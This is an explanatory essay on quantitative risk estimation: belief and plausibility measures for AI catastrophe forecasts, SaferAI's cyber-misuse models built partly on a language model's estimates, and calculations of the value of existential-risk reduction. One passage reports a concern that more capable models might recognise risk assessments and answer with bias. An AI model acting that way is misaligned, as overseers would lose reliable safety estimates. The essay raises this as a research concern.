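The last figure assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Giving each hidden side an even chance of having a star would instead yield 5/12, or 42%. Belief and plausibility require neither assumption, and the gap between them shows how much you don't know.

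Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that represent the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance, and that add up to 1. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which is 1/3 here. Plausibility is 1 minus the second number.

He applies this to the starting estimates of the institute's two groups. The concerned group's 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a firm judgement that catastrophe has a one-in-four chance. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where there is hardly any evidence either way and catastrophe is almost entirely plausible. A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell which was meant.

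The groups might even agree about the evidence for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In this invented case, all of the 250-fold difference comes from how strong each group thinks the evidence against catastrophe is. Lohn doubts that the groups really agreed about the evidence for catastrophe, since they gave different reasons. The concerned group pointed to less intelligent species that died out after humans arrived, and the sceptics to how slowly the world usually changes. To find out, someone would also have to ask both groups how strong they think the evidence for catastrophe is and, separately, how strong they think the evidence against it is.

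A weakness of the method is that when an analyst combines experts' estimates, the choice of formula can matter more than the experts' answers, as with Bates's averages. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both treat the rest as ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, a common formula called Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. For the same answers, Yager's rule, which treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

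Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results and that his figures are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He aims to communicate risk better, and doesn't claim that belief and plausibility would be more accurate than probabilities.

Lohn's numbers may also be of limited help with a decision, because they show when ignorance matters to the choice but don't settle it. A ticket that pays $1 if the die shows a star is worth buying for 10 cents and not for 70 cents, whatever is on the hidden sides. At 40 cents, the answer depends on those sides, so the buyer must either look at more of them or make an assumption.

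### How the forecasters answer

Many of the forecasters conceded that their estimates were rough or speculative, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. According to Lohn, the researchers who ran these studies have since said that alternatives to probability, including his, deserve more weight.

They defend the numbers mainly as a way to locate disagreements. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues that without a reference set of probabilities it is much harder to discuss where people differ on a complicated policy. The adversarial collaboration partly supports him, since it showed that the two groups expect similar technology by 2100 but disagree about what it will do. It could not have shown this if the groups had said only whether they were worried.

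The institute has also focused much of its AI work on nearer dangers, such as AI-enabled epidemics and cyberattacks, where it reports that superforecasters and specialists tend to agree more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor object less to such forecasts when people can check them. They accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to do so again, if the milestones are clearly defined and matter outside the laboratory.

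The questions due in 2030 will provide such a check on both groups, though perhaps a weak one. On the METR question, the concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. A yes would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, but both groups expect a no, which would favour the sceptics' forecast by only 99 to 75. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record up to 2030 should raise trust in a forecast for 2100.

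Some of the sceptics thought the size of the gap mattered little for policy. One said that the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Like Bates's advice to individuals, this argument is easier to defend for precautions that take little money or effort than for a ban on open models or a long halt to AI development.

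## SaferAI's models of AI misuse and the setting of risk limits

A government that restricts AI needs a way to decide which systems to restrict. Regulators in some other industries set a numerical limit on risk, whereas AI companies mostly set limits on what their models can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

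The research organisation SaferAI has proposed a way to calculate that risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks, using models that estimate economic damage in dollars, not the chance of an existential catastrophe. They believe the method would also work for loss of control over AI, but they haven't shown this.

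### From test scores to annual damage

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. SaferAI modelled nine, favouring those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each step of the attack, and the damage from a success.
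3. Estimate each parameter for attackers who do not use AI, using past data and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) called Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, and run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the annual damage.

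If an attack has n necessary steps, the calculation is

annual damage = A × F × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

where A is the number of attackers, F the attempts per attacker, each p the chance of passing a step once the attacker has passed the one before, and D the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. (These figures are invented.) The damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups, the attempts, the overall chance of success and the damage per success by 20% each, the total would roughly double to $41 million.

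Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This avoids a problem with Bates's survey, where mixing different people's answers removed most of the high totals.

### What the nine models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers with no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The October 2025 AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates further.

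In the other two scenarios, espionage by elite state teams and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 level lowered expected damage. One reason was a judgement that current tools would get in skilled attackers' way. Another was an accident of the method. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the average as

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value in the distribution, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI these are $1 million, $10 million and $200 million, which gives a mean of $40 million. An estimator who expects AI to make things slightly worse might answer $8 million, $12 million and $20 million. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by two-thirds to $12.7 million, because the new range leaves out the very costly cases. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often narrowed the range in this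 way, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

No single parameter drove the increases. Three of the four mattered a great deal in some scenarios and little in others, while the fourth, the number of attempts per attacker, was never the largest influence. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The ranges were wide, and they grew wider in almost every scenario as AI became more capable. The error bars cover only the middle half of the simulated values. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that the mean lay above the top of the error bar. With a lognormal distribution, this requires the top of the 90% range to be at least 85 times the bottom. All four parameters contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so learning one of them exactly would still have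 left a wide range.

### Language models as estimators

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make up to 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, and then revise them after a discussion. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project.

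For the other eight scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five fictional experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

For the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, the experts' total would be about 37 times the language model's. In practice, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

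Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. Some of the language model's answers were inconsistent, since they implied that an AI that could solve both harder and easier tasks posed less risk than one that could solve only the easier ones. But one of the human experts gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty, which is also hard to defend.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn of circularity, because a language model would be judging the danger of systems like itself. More capable models might recognise such an assessment and give biased answers. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff, still want to develop the technique alongside human oversight because suitable experts are scarce.

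In SaferAI's comparison, the language model differed from the experts mainly on quantities, so it could underrate scenarios in which AI mostly adds attackers or damage, compared with those in which AI mostly improves the chance of success. The model would still rank the scenarios correctly if its estimates were too low by the same factor in all of them, but the comparison gives little reason to expect that.

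### Three uses and what each requires

Murray and colleagues propose using the models to choose defences, to choose what to measure next and to set limits on risk.

Choosing defences within one scenario doesn't require an accurate estimate of its total damage, because each scenario is a chain of steps and halving the chance of any step halves the expected damage. Someone dividing money between scenarios also needs to know how much damage to expect from each relative to the others.

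The models can also rank the steps of an attack by how often attackers fail at them. In the small-business scenario, two steps swapped places once attackers had late-2025 AI, so such a ranking may soon be out of date. The ranking also doesn't determine which steps to defend. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* accepts that some defenders might strengthen defences at the steps where attackers already struggle, and others at the steps where attackers usually succeed.

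Analysts can choose what to measure next by finding the parameter with the largest variance share, or the one that experts disagree about most. They can also compare how much risk estimates change with each indicator. The human experts' estimates changed much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench uses real software flaws and has harder tasks. This suggests that more realistic tests would be more informative, even if the dollar figures are wrong. As with Bates's ranking, analysts still have to ask whether the answer would change a decision.

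A risk limit requires a trustworthy estimate of total risk. Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

A regulator would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure is this rare. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from parts they can test and from an understanding of how those parts fail together. SaferAI's models have the same form, but most of their inputs are opinions.

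Suppose a regulator limited the damage from misuse of an AI system to $1 billion a year, and a model gave a lognormal estimate of the damage with a median of $300 million and a 90% range from $30 million to $3 billion. The mean would be about $800 million, and the true figure would have about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit. The system would pass if the regulator used the median or the mean, but fail if she required 95% confidence that the damage was within the limit. A safeguard that halved the damage would reduce the chance of exceeding the limit to about 9%, so the system would still fail the 95% test. But she could be confident that this safeguard was better than an equally expensive one that cut the damage by a tenth.

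Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that setting limits may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough to set priorities. Many current models may give only a lower bound because they leave out many scenarios. A lower bound above the limit would show that a system had breached it, but one below the limit would not show that the system was safe enough.

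In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons and priorities. The US nuclear regulator reached a similar conclusion about the Reactor Safety Study, which SaferAI takes as its example, but later adopted a numerical benchmark for reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. SaferAI hopes that AI models will improve in the same way, though reactor analysts could draw on records of how individual parts fail.

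### Why the totals could be wrong

The nine scenarios cover only part of the total risk from cyber attacks. SaferAI had to define each scenario narrowly to make the questions answerable, and covering most of the risk would take many more models.

The models also treat some parameters as independent when they probably aren't. If AI doubles the chance of success in the invented example, the damage rises from $20 million to $40 million. But more profitable attacks should attract more attackers, and if their number also doubled, the damage would be $80 million. Analysts could model these connections, but ten parameters form 45 pairs, and experts would have to estimate how each pair moves together. By contrast, assuming that defenders never improve makes the totals too high.

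The models also handle extreme outcomes poorly. Suppose 1,000 successful attacks a year cost $200,000 each, or $200 million a year, and each year there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a single attack that costs $100 billion. That possibility adds an average of $1 billion a year, five times as much as all the ordinary attacks. An expert who pictured only typical attacks would miss most of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total where such extremes matter, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

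Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the worst AI disasters may be ones nobody has imagined, since people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They want one group to write detailed scenarios and an independent group of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. The US terrorism insurance programme has done something similar, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack on Atlanta. Repeating the proposed exercise would leave fewer disasters unimagined, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that some would always remain.

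A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that the detailed models improve the estimate. He thought experts would estimate annual damage better if SaferAI described an AI system and asked them for the figure directly, because they could then allow for attackers chasing profits and defenders responding. He argued that if experts agree about every parameter but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model's structure, and that multiplying their parameter estimates hides this disagreement.

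SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering a broad one may be imagining different scenarios. It also pointed out that a direct estimate would not show which parameters the risk comes from. That is a good reason to use the detailed models for choosing defences, but it doesn't make their totals more accurate. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed ones, but has not had the time or money.

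### Comparing predictions with incidents

SaferAI said in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it had not yet compared its models with real incidents. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that AI risk models in general still lacked this kind of check. They said that common databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part, and that reports of the damage from attacks vary widely. They added that attacks without AI will become harder to find for comparison as more attackers use it.

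Some of the predictions are testable. One model implies that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, each group will carry out a certain kind of ransomware attack so much more often that security firms should notice. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records showed no change, that would be strong evidence against it. A rise would be weaker evidence in its favour, because criminals' habits are changing at the same time as AI and could also have caused the rise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes a different Bayesian network for setting limits, suggests testing a model by giving it the data from before a new incident and checking whether it predicts what happened.

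These checks would be harder for other dangers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried similar steps on biological risk and found ambiguous evidence about how much AI helps, with estimates that came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. Loss of control is harder still, because the risk doesn't exist without AI, which leaves no baseline, and there is no record of such a catastrophe. In the discussion below its summary, SaferAI says it is taking a "very different approach" to loss of control that is more qualitative.

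## What lowering the risk is worth, and when its size matters

A regulator can use a risk limit to decide which AI systems to refuse. A philanthropist choosing between reducing existential risk and buying malaria nets needs to know what a given cut in risk is worth. In the simplest model of the problem, a high level of risk either leaves the value of that cut unchanged or lowers it. This may surprise her, since people usually do more about likely dangers than unlikely ones.

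### A constant risk in every century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes this model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that a catastrophe means extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. Humanity enjoys a century's value only if it survives that century, so the future is worth

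v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

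f × r × v/r = f × v

and r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, while halving a 2% risk adds only one, but in the second case the future that humanity would survive to enjoy is worth ten times as much.

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Value of halving this century's risk | Value of cutting it by two points |
|---|---|---|---|
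| 20% | 5v | 0.5v | 0.1v |
| 4% | 25v | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.5v | 1v |

The last column follows from dividing the two percentage points by r. If a budget lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it does five times as much good when the risk is 4% as when it is 20%. The philanthropist doesn't need to know the risk if the budget lowers it by a fixed proportion instead.

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v, which is far less than some well-known claims imply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives, because a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ people in all. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity would have to survive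 ten million centuries for those people to exist. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of at most about two in a million per century. If the risk were a constant 20% per century, the same cut in this century's risk would save about 50 lives on average.

Other versions of the model make a cut in risk worth more, but they don't support the pessimist's case, because the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. If the value of each century grows steadily, with the second worth 2v and the third 3v, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If every century is instead worth v, a 10% cut in every century's risk forever is worth about 0.56v at a risk of 20% and 11v at a risk of 1%. A philanthropist choosing between a temporary measure and a permanent one therefore does need some idea of the risk, because the permanent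 cut is worth about six times as much as a one-century cut at 20% and about 111 times as much at 1%.

### When the danger is temporary

In this model, r is both the risk this century and the risk in later centuries. A higher risk this century makes a proportional cut in it more valuable, while a higher risk in later centuries makes surviving this one less valuable. These effects cancel only because the model assumes the two risks are equal.

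Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to manage them, but if it survives the next few centuries it will be much safer. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and q in every century after that. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

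f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than f × v. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth when the present risk is 20% a century. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the cut would be worth 0.1v.

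| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

If the danger lasts only for this century, the formula simplifies to f × r × v/q. Halving a 20% risk is then worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, as common sense suggests, and cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting risk. If the danger lasts longer, the part of the gain that comes from reaching safety is greatest when r is 1/N, which is 20% for five dangerous centuries. Above that level, a proportional cut is again worth less the higher the risk.

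Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough, though some people hope that greater wisdom or space settlements will reduce it. Humanity might grow wiser by uniting, for instance, but at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's population each, and Thorstad reckons that merging such countries into one actor would make existential risk at most 20 times as important to the decision-maker. Space settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at one in six. A few colonists on Mars might not be safe from a hostile AI.

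Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from economics. In a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology, not consumption, that countries will leave the spending to one another, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. He doesn't discuss the idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because he considers the subject too large for the paper.

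These are reasons to think the hypothesis is probably false, but a philanthropist who maximises expected value can't ignore it just because it is improbable. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects a 20% risk forever. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.7v on average, 17 times its value without the hypothesis, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the hypothesis is true. Some philosophers deny that an unlikely but enormous gain should dominate a decision. She could set the hypothesis aside if she agreed with them, but she would no longer be maximising expected value.

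Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets the risk and the value differ in every year:

(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

Users can enter any pattern of risk, including several dangerous periods separated by safer ones, and any pattern of growth. They also choose how long a measure's effect lasts, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. A law that a later government repeals might reduce the risk for five years, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

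In his worked example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is about 0.22% a year for the first century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth as much as 28.6 years of the world at its present value. It would be worth about 290 years if the effect lasted 50 years, but only about 2.5 years if the effect lasted five years and the risk stayed at 0.22% a year after the first century. A funder who compared two measures by how much they cut the annual risk, without asking for how long, could misjudge their relative value by a factor of ten.

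The example's constant later risk is also a strong assumption. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving for a million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which makes it almost impossible for a civilisation to last as long as many species have. If the later risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a century, the safe future is worth about 5,000v on average, and 99% of that value comes from the lower risk. The value of reducing risk now therefore depends heavily on the lowest later risk that an analyst considers credible, which is among the hardest quantities in the field to estimate.

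### Three risk estimates for biosecurity

In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by preventing human extinction from a biological catastrophe. As Thorstad sets out their calculation,

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a large biosecurity programme, $250 billion. N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected per century without the programme, and R is the proportion of those catastrophes the programme would prevent, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie set at 1%. L is the number of life-years a catastrophe would destroy, which they set at 10¹⁶ by assuming a population of 10 billion for a million years.

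The three models give estimates of N that differ by a factor of up to 12,500, so they don't narrow down the risk. But the programme never costs more than about $1,600 per life-year, and many governments are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for one. All three models therefore lead to the same recommendation, that the programme is worth its cost.

Thorstad objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignored every other threat. Preventing a biological catastrophe doesn't secure a million years, because humanity may still die out from another cause. If the total risk from all causes is r in every century and the programme works only in this one, each catastrophe it prevents saves v/r, where v is now a trillion life-years (10 billion people for 100 years). The table gives the resulting cost per life-year.

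| Risk model | Catastrophes per century (N) | Original cost | Cost if total risk is 1% a century | Cost if total risk is 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $25 to $50 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $150,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

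(Thorstad prints $5.00 where his formula gives $0.50, and $13 where it gives $25.)

At a total risk of 1%, the correction shortens the expected future from 10,000 centuries to 100, which multiplies the cost by about 100. At 20%, it shortens the expected future to five centuries and multiplies the cost by 2,000. The programme is then still cost-effective by government standards under model 1, but not under model 2, and it is close to the threshold under model 3. Thorstad's own standard is stricter. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, and at a total risk of 20% the programme costs more than that under every model.

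He also calculates the cost if the programme lowered biological risk by 1% in every century forever, which he thinks is what Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant. At a total risk of 20%, this cost is a fifth of the figure in the last column. But their formula includes only one century's catastrophes, so the one-century version seems the fairer comparison.

Defenders of the original figures can reply that we live in a time of perils, after which the risk will be much lower. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one, surviving this century is worth v/0.0001, or 10¹⁶ life-years, which is the number Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. What Thorstad calls a mistake is therefore equivalent to an optimistic assumption about later centuries. He is right that Millett and Snyder-Beattie should have defended that assumption, since it changes the answer 2,000-fold.

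Thorstad's other correction allows for a population smaller than the 10 billion people an area could support. In most rich countries, women have had fewer than two children on average for decades. If the world average settles at 1.66, as one projection assumes, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't apply this correction to the biosecurity estimate, but if 25 billion people each live for 100 years, L falls to 2.5 × 10¹² and every original cost rises 4,000-fold. This correction overlaps with the one for later risk, since most of those people would be born within the next few centuries, before later catastrophes had many chances to occur. Multiplying the two corrections would therefore exaggerate the fall in L.

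Thorstad considers two reasons why births might recover. Groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and children often don't share their parents' preferences. Technology might make raising children easier, but washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. Both replies are reasonable for the next century or two, but much weaker for a forecast of how many people will ever live. A 1% chance that the population stays at 10 billion for a million years would add 40 times as many expected life-years as the whole projection contains.

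Benefits to people alive today are also part of the case for the programme, as Thorstad acknowledges for some measures of this kind. If the 8 billion people alive today have about 40 years left each, the programme would save a year of their lives for roughly $4,000 to $16,000 under model 1. A government could justify that without counting any later generation. Under the other two models, each year of life saved would cost over $500,000. If only people alive today count, the dispute about later risk no longer matters, but whether the programme is worth its cost depends on the size of the present risk.

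### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Biosecurity spending costs money and reduces a risk, whereas scientific research brings large benefits but may also increase a risk by making it easier to engineer a dangerous virus. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science. He compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause delays the benefits of research, but it also delays the start of a more dangerous period by a year.

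A simple version considers a parent who wants the best for a child and a grandchild. Let d be the extra annual chance of dying once dangerous biotechnology is available. If that period starts a year earlier, the child faces an extra chance d of dying, which would also prevent the grandchild's life, so the cost is 2d lifetimes. The grandchild gains about 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

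2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which makes d about 0.19%. Clancy's full model uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Delay before research affects the average person | 74 years: 20 to become technology, 54 to spread |
| Annual growth in income per person from science and technology | 1%, or 0.75% in the year that a pause affects |
| Share of the gains in life expectancy that come from science | 56% |
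| Worth of one year of healthy life | the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year |
| Start of the dangerous period | 15 years from 2023 |
| Chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide | 2% |

The last value acts like a discount rate because it makes later benefits count for less. Clancy bases it mainly on the chance of transformative AI.

He estimates the risk using the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions after debating one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The experts' medians were 8% and about 10%.

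Clancy first adjusts these answers for the chance that some other catastrophe or an AI-driven boom changes the world first. He then looks for a sudden rise in annual risk that would fit the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and leans towards the more dangerous patterns that fit. Finally, he uses a follow-up survey to estimate deaths from pandemics, assuming that pandemics that kill 1% to 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones that humanity survives kill 20%. The forecasters themselves gave none of the resulting annual figures, and Clancy warns that the evidence for any rise in risk is weak.

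| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done per dollar of science, counting deaths but not extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Annual chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does net harm | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 470 years |

The figure in the second row is relative to giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and comes from the more cautious of Clancy's two health models. Without any new danger it would be 69. The experts' estimate of d is 18 times the superforecasters', but the benefits of faster science exceed the harms under both estimates, because the harms equal the benefits only when d reaches about 0.13%. Clancy calculates that this holds even if the danger begins immediately.

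The conclusion changes when extinction is included, because the expected loss from one more year of danger is then roughly the annual chance of extinction multiplied by everything humanity would lose. Clancy measures that loss in years of the present world's wellbeing. The last row of the table gives the break-even values, with a range because he uses both models of health. On the experts' figures, anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than about 500 such years should not want science to go faster. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is at least 19,000 years.

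Many ordinary views fall between these two thresholds. Suppose the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1% a year, and an analyst discounts the future by 0.2% a year, the rate used in an earlier report on research that Clancy cites. By Clancy's formula, the future is then worth about 1,750 years of present wellbeing. At that value, faster science does net harm if the experts' estimate is right and net good if the superforecasters' is, so the verdict depends on whose forecast the analyst trusts. The two forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of about 140, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

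He also points out that even their estimate may not settle the matter. If there is a one in a trillion chance that humanity will spread through the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for billions of years, the future is worth at least a million years of present wellbeing, and faster science is not worth the risk under either forecast. High risk in later centuries would make the future worth less. In the constant-risk model, a 20% risk per century makes it worth 400 years, which is within the experts' range. Someone pessimistic about later centuries might therefore accept faster science even if they believe the experts about engineered viruses.

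Some doubts about the model's structure could matter more than the choice of forecasters. If the dangerous knowledge is already public and only better AI is needed to use it, pausing academic science would not delay the danger, and faster science would be worthwhile on both groups' figures. Faster science might also shorten the dangerous period, if defensive research follows the research that creates the threat. Clancy notes that funding for AIDS and Covid-19 research rose quickly once those diseases appeared, and that both groups expected the annual risk of engineered pandemics to decline after 2050. His main calculation does not include an end to the dangerous period.

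### Where the break-even point lies

The size of the total risk matters when a decision-maker is weighing a cut in risk against something else, such as money, economic growth or lives today, and the range she finds credible includes the break-even point, the level of risk at which her options are equally good. She can ignore it if that whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, or if the total risk scales the benefits of all her options equally, as it does with the steps of a pure chain.

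The biosecurity programme is worth funding if the true number of catastrophes per century is higher than the figure in the table. That figure depends on how much the funder would pay for a year of life and how long she expects humanity to last. The three models of biological risk give estimates from 0.0000016 to 0.02 catastrophes per century.

| Most she would pay per life-year | Survival secures a million years | Total risk is 20% in every century |
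|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.00000005: fund it under all three models | 0.0001: the models disagree |
| $100 | 0.000025: model 2 leaves the choice open | 0.05: reject it under all three models |

In the top left and bottom right cells, a more precise estimate of biological risk would change her choice only if it fell outside the range of all three models. In the other two cells, an estimate within that range could change her choice. With a limit of $50,000 and a total risk of 20%, she would fund the programme under model 1 and reject it under model 2. If she trusted model 3, she would need to narrow its estimate before deciding, because the break-even point of 0.0001 lies inside that model's range.

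## How to tell which use a model supports

If a funder's break-even point falls within a model's range, she needs a narrower estimate before she can choose. Of the eight cases, only the asteroid searches clearly produced one. The other models mostly gave analysts items to rank, and the analysts differed widely in how they could check the ranking.

| Case | Did the estimate narrow? | What did analysts rank? | What checked the ranking? |
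|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and natural extinction | Yes: counts of large asteroids once differed by a factor of two, and now differ by about 7% | Sizes to search for first | Discoveries, and a second analysis with a new wave model |
| Reactors and accidental nuclear war | No: the regulator withdrew support for its total, and the war model's range is 350-fold | Accident sequences; moving submarines against lowering alerts | Three Mile Island, weakly; a version of the war model in which only crises are dangerous |
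| Engineered pandemics | No total attempted | Types of attacker; hard steps against easy ones | A separate theoretical model that mostly agreed |
| Carlsmith's six steps | No: reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to over 77% | Premises that divide people most | Other people's answers |
| Bates's recalculation | No: the fall came from the choice of average | Research questions, with containment first | A comparison with 14 self-described experts |
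| Forecasters who disagree | Barely: the medians still differed by a factor of 167 | Questions that would change minds | Nothing yet, since most of the questions run until 2030 |
| SaferAI's misuse models | No: the ranges mostly widened as AI improved | Steps to defend, indicators to measure | For one scenario, human estimates beside a language model's |
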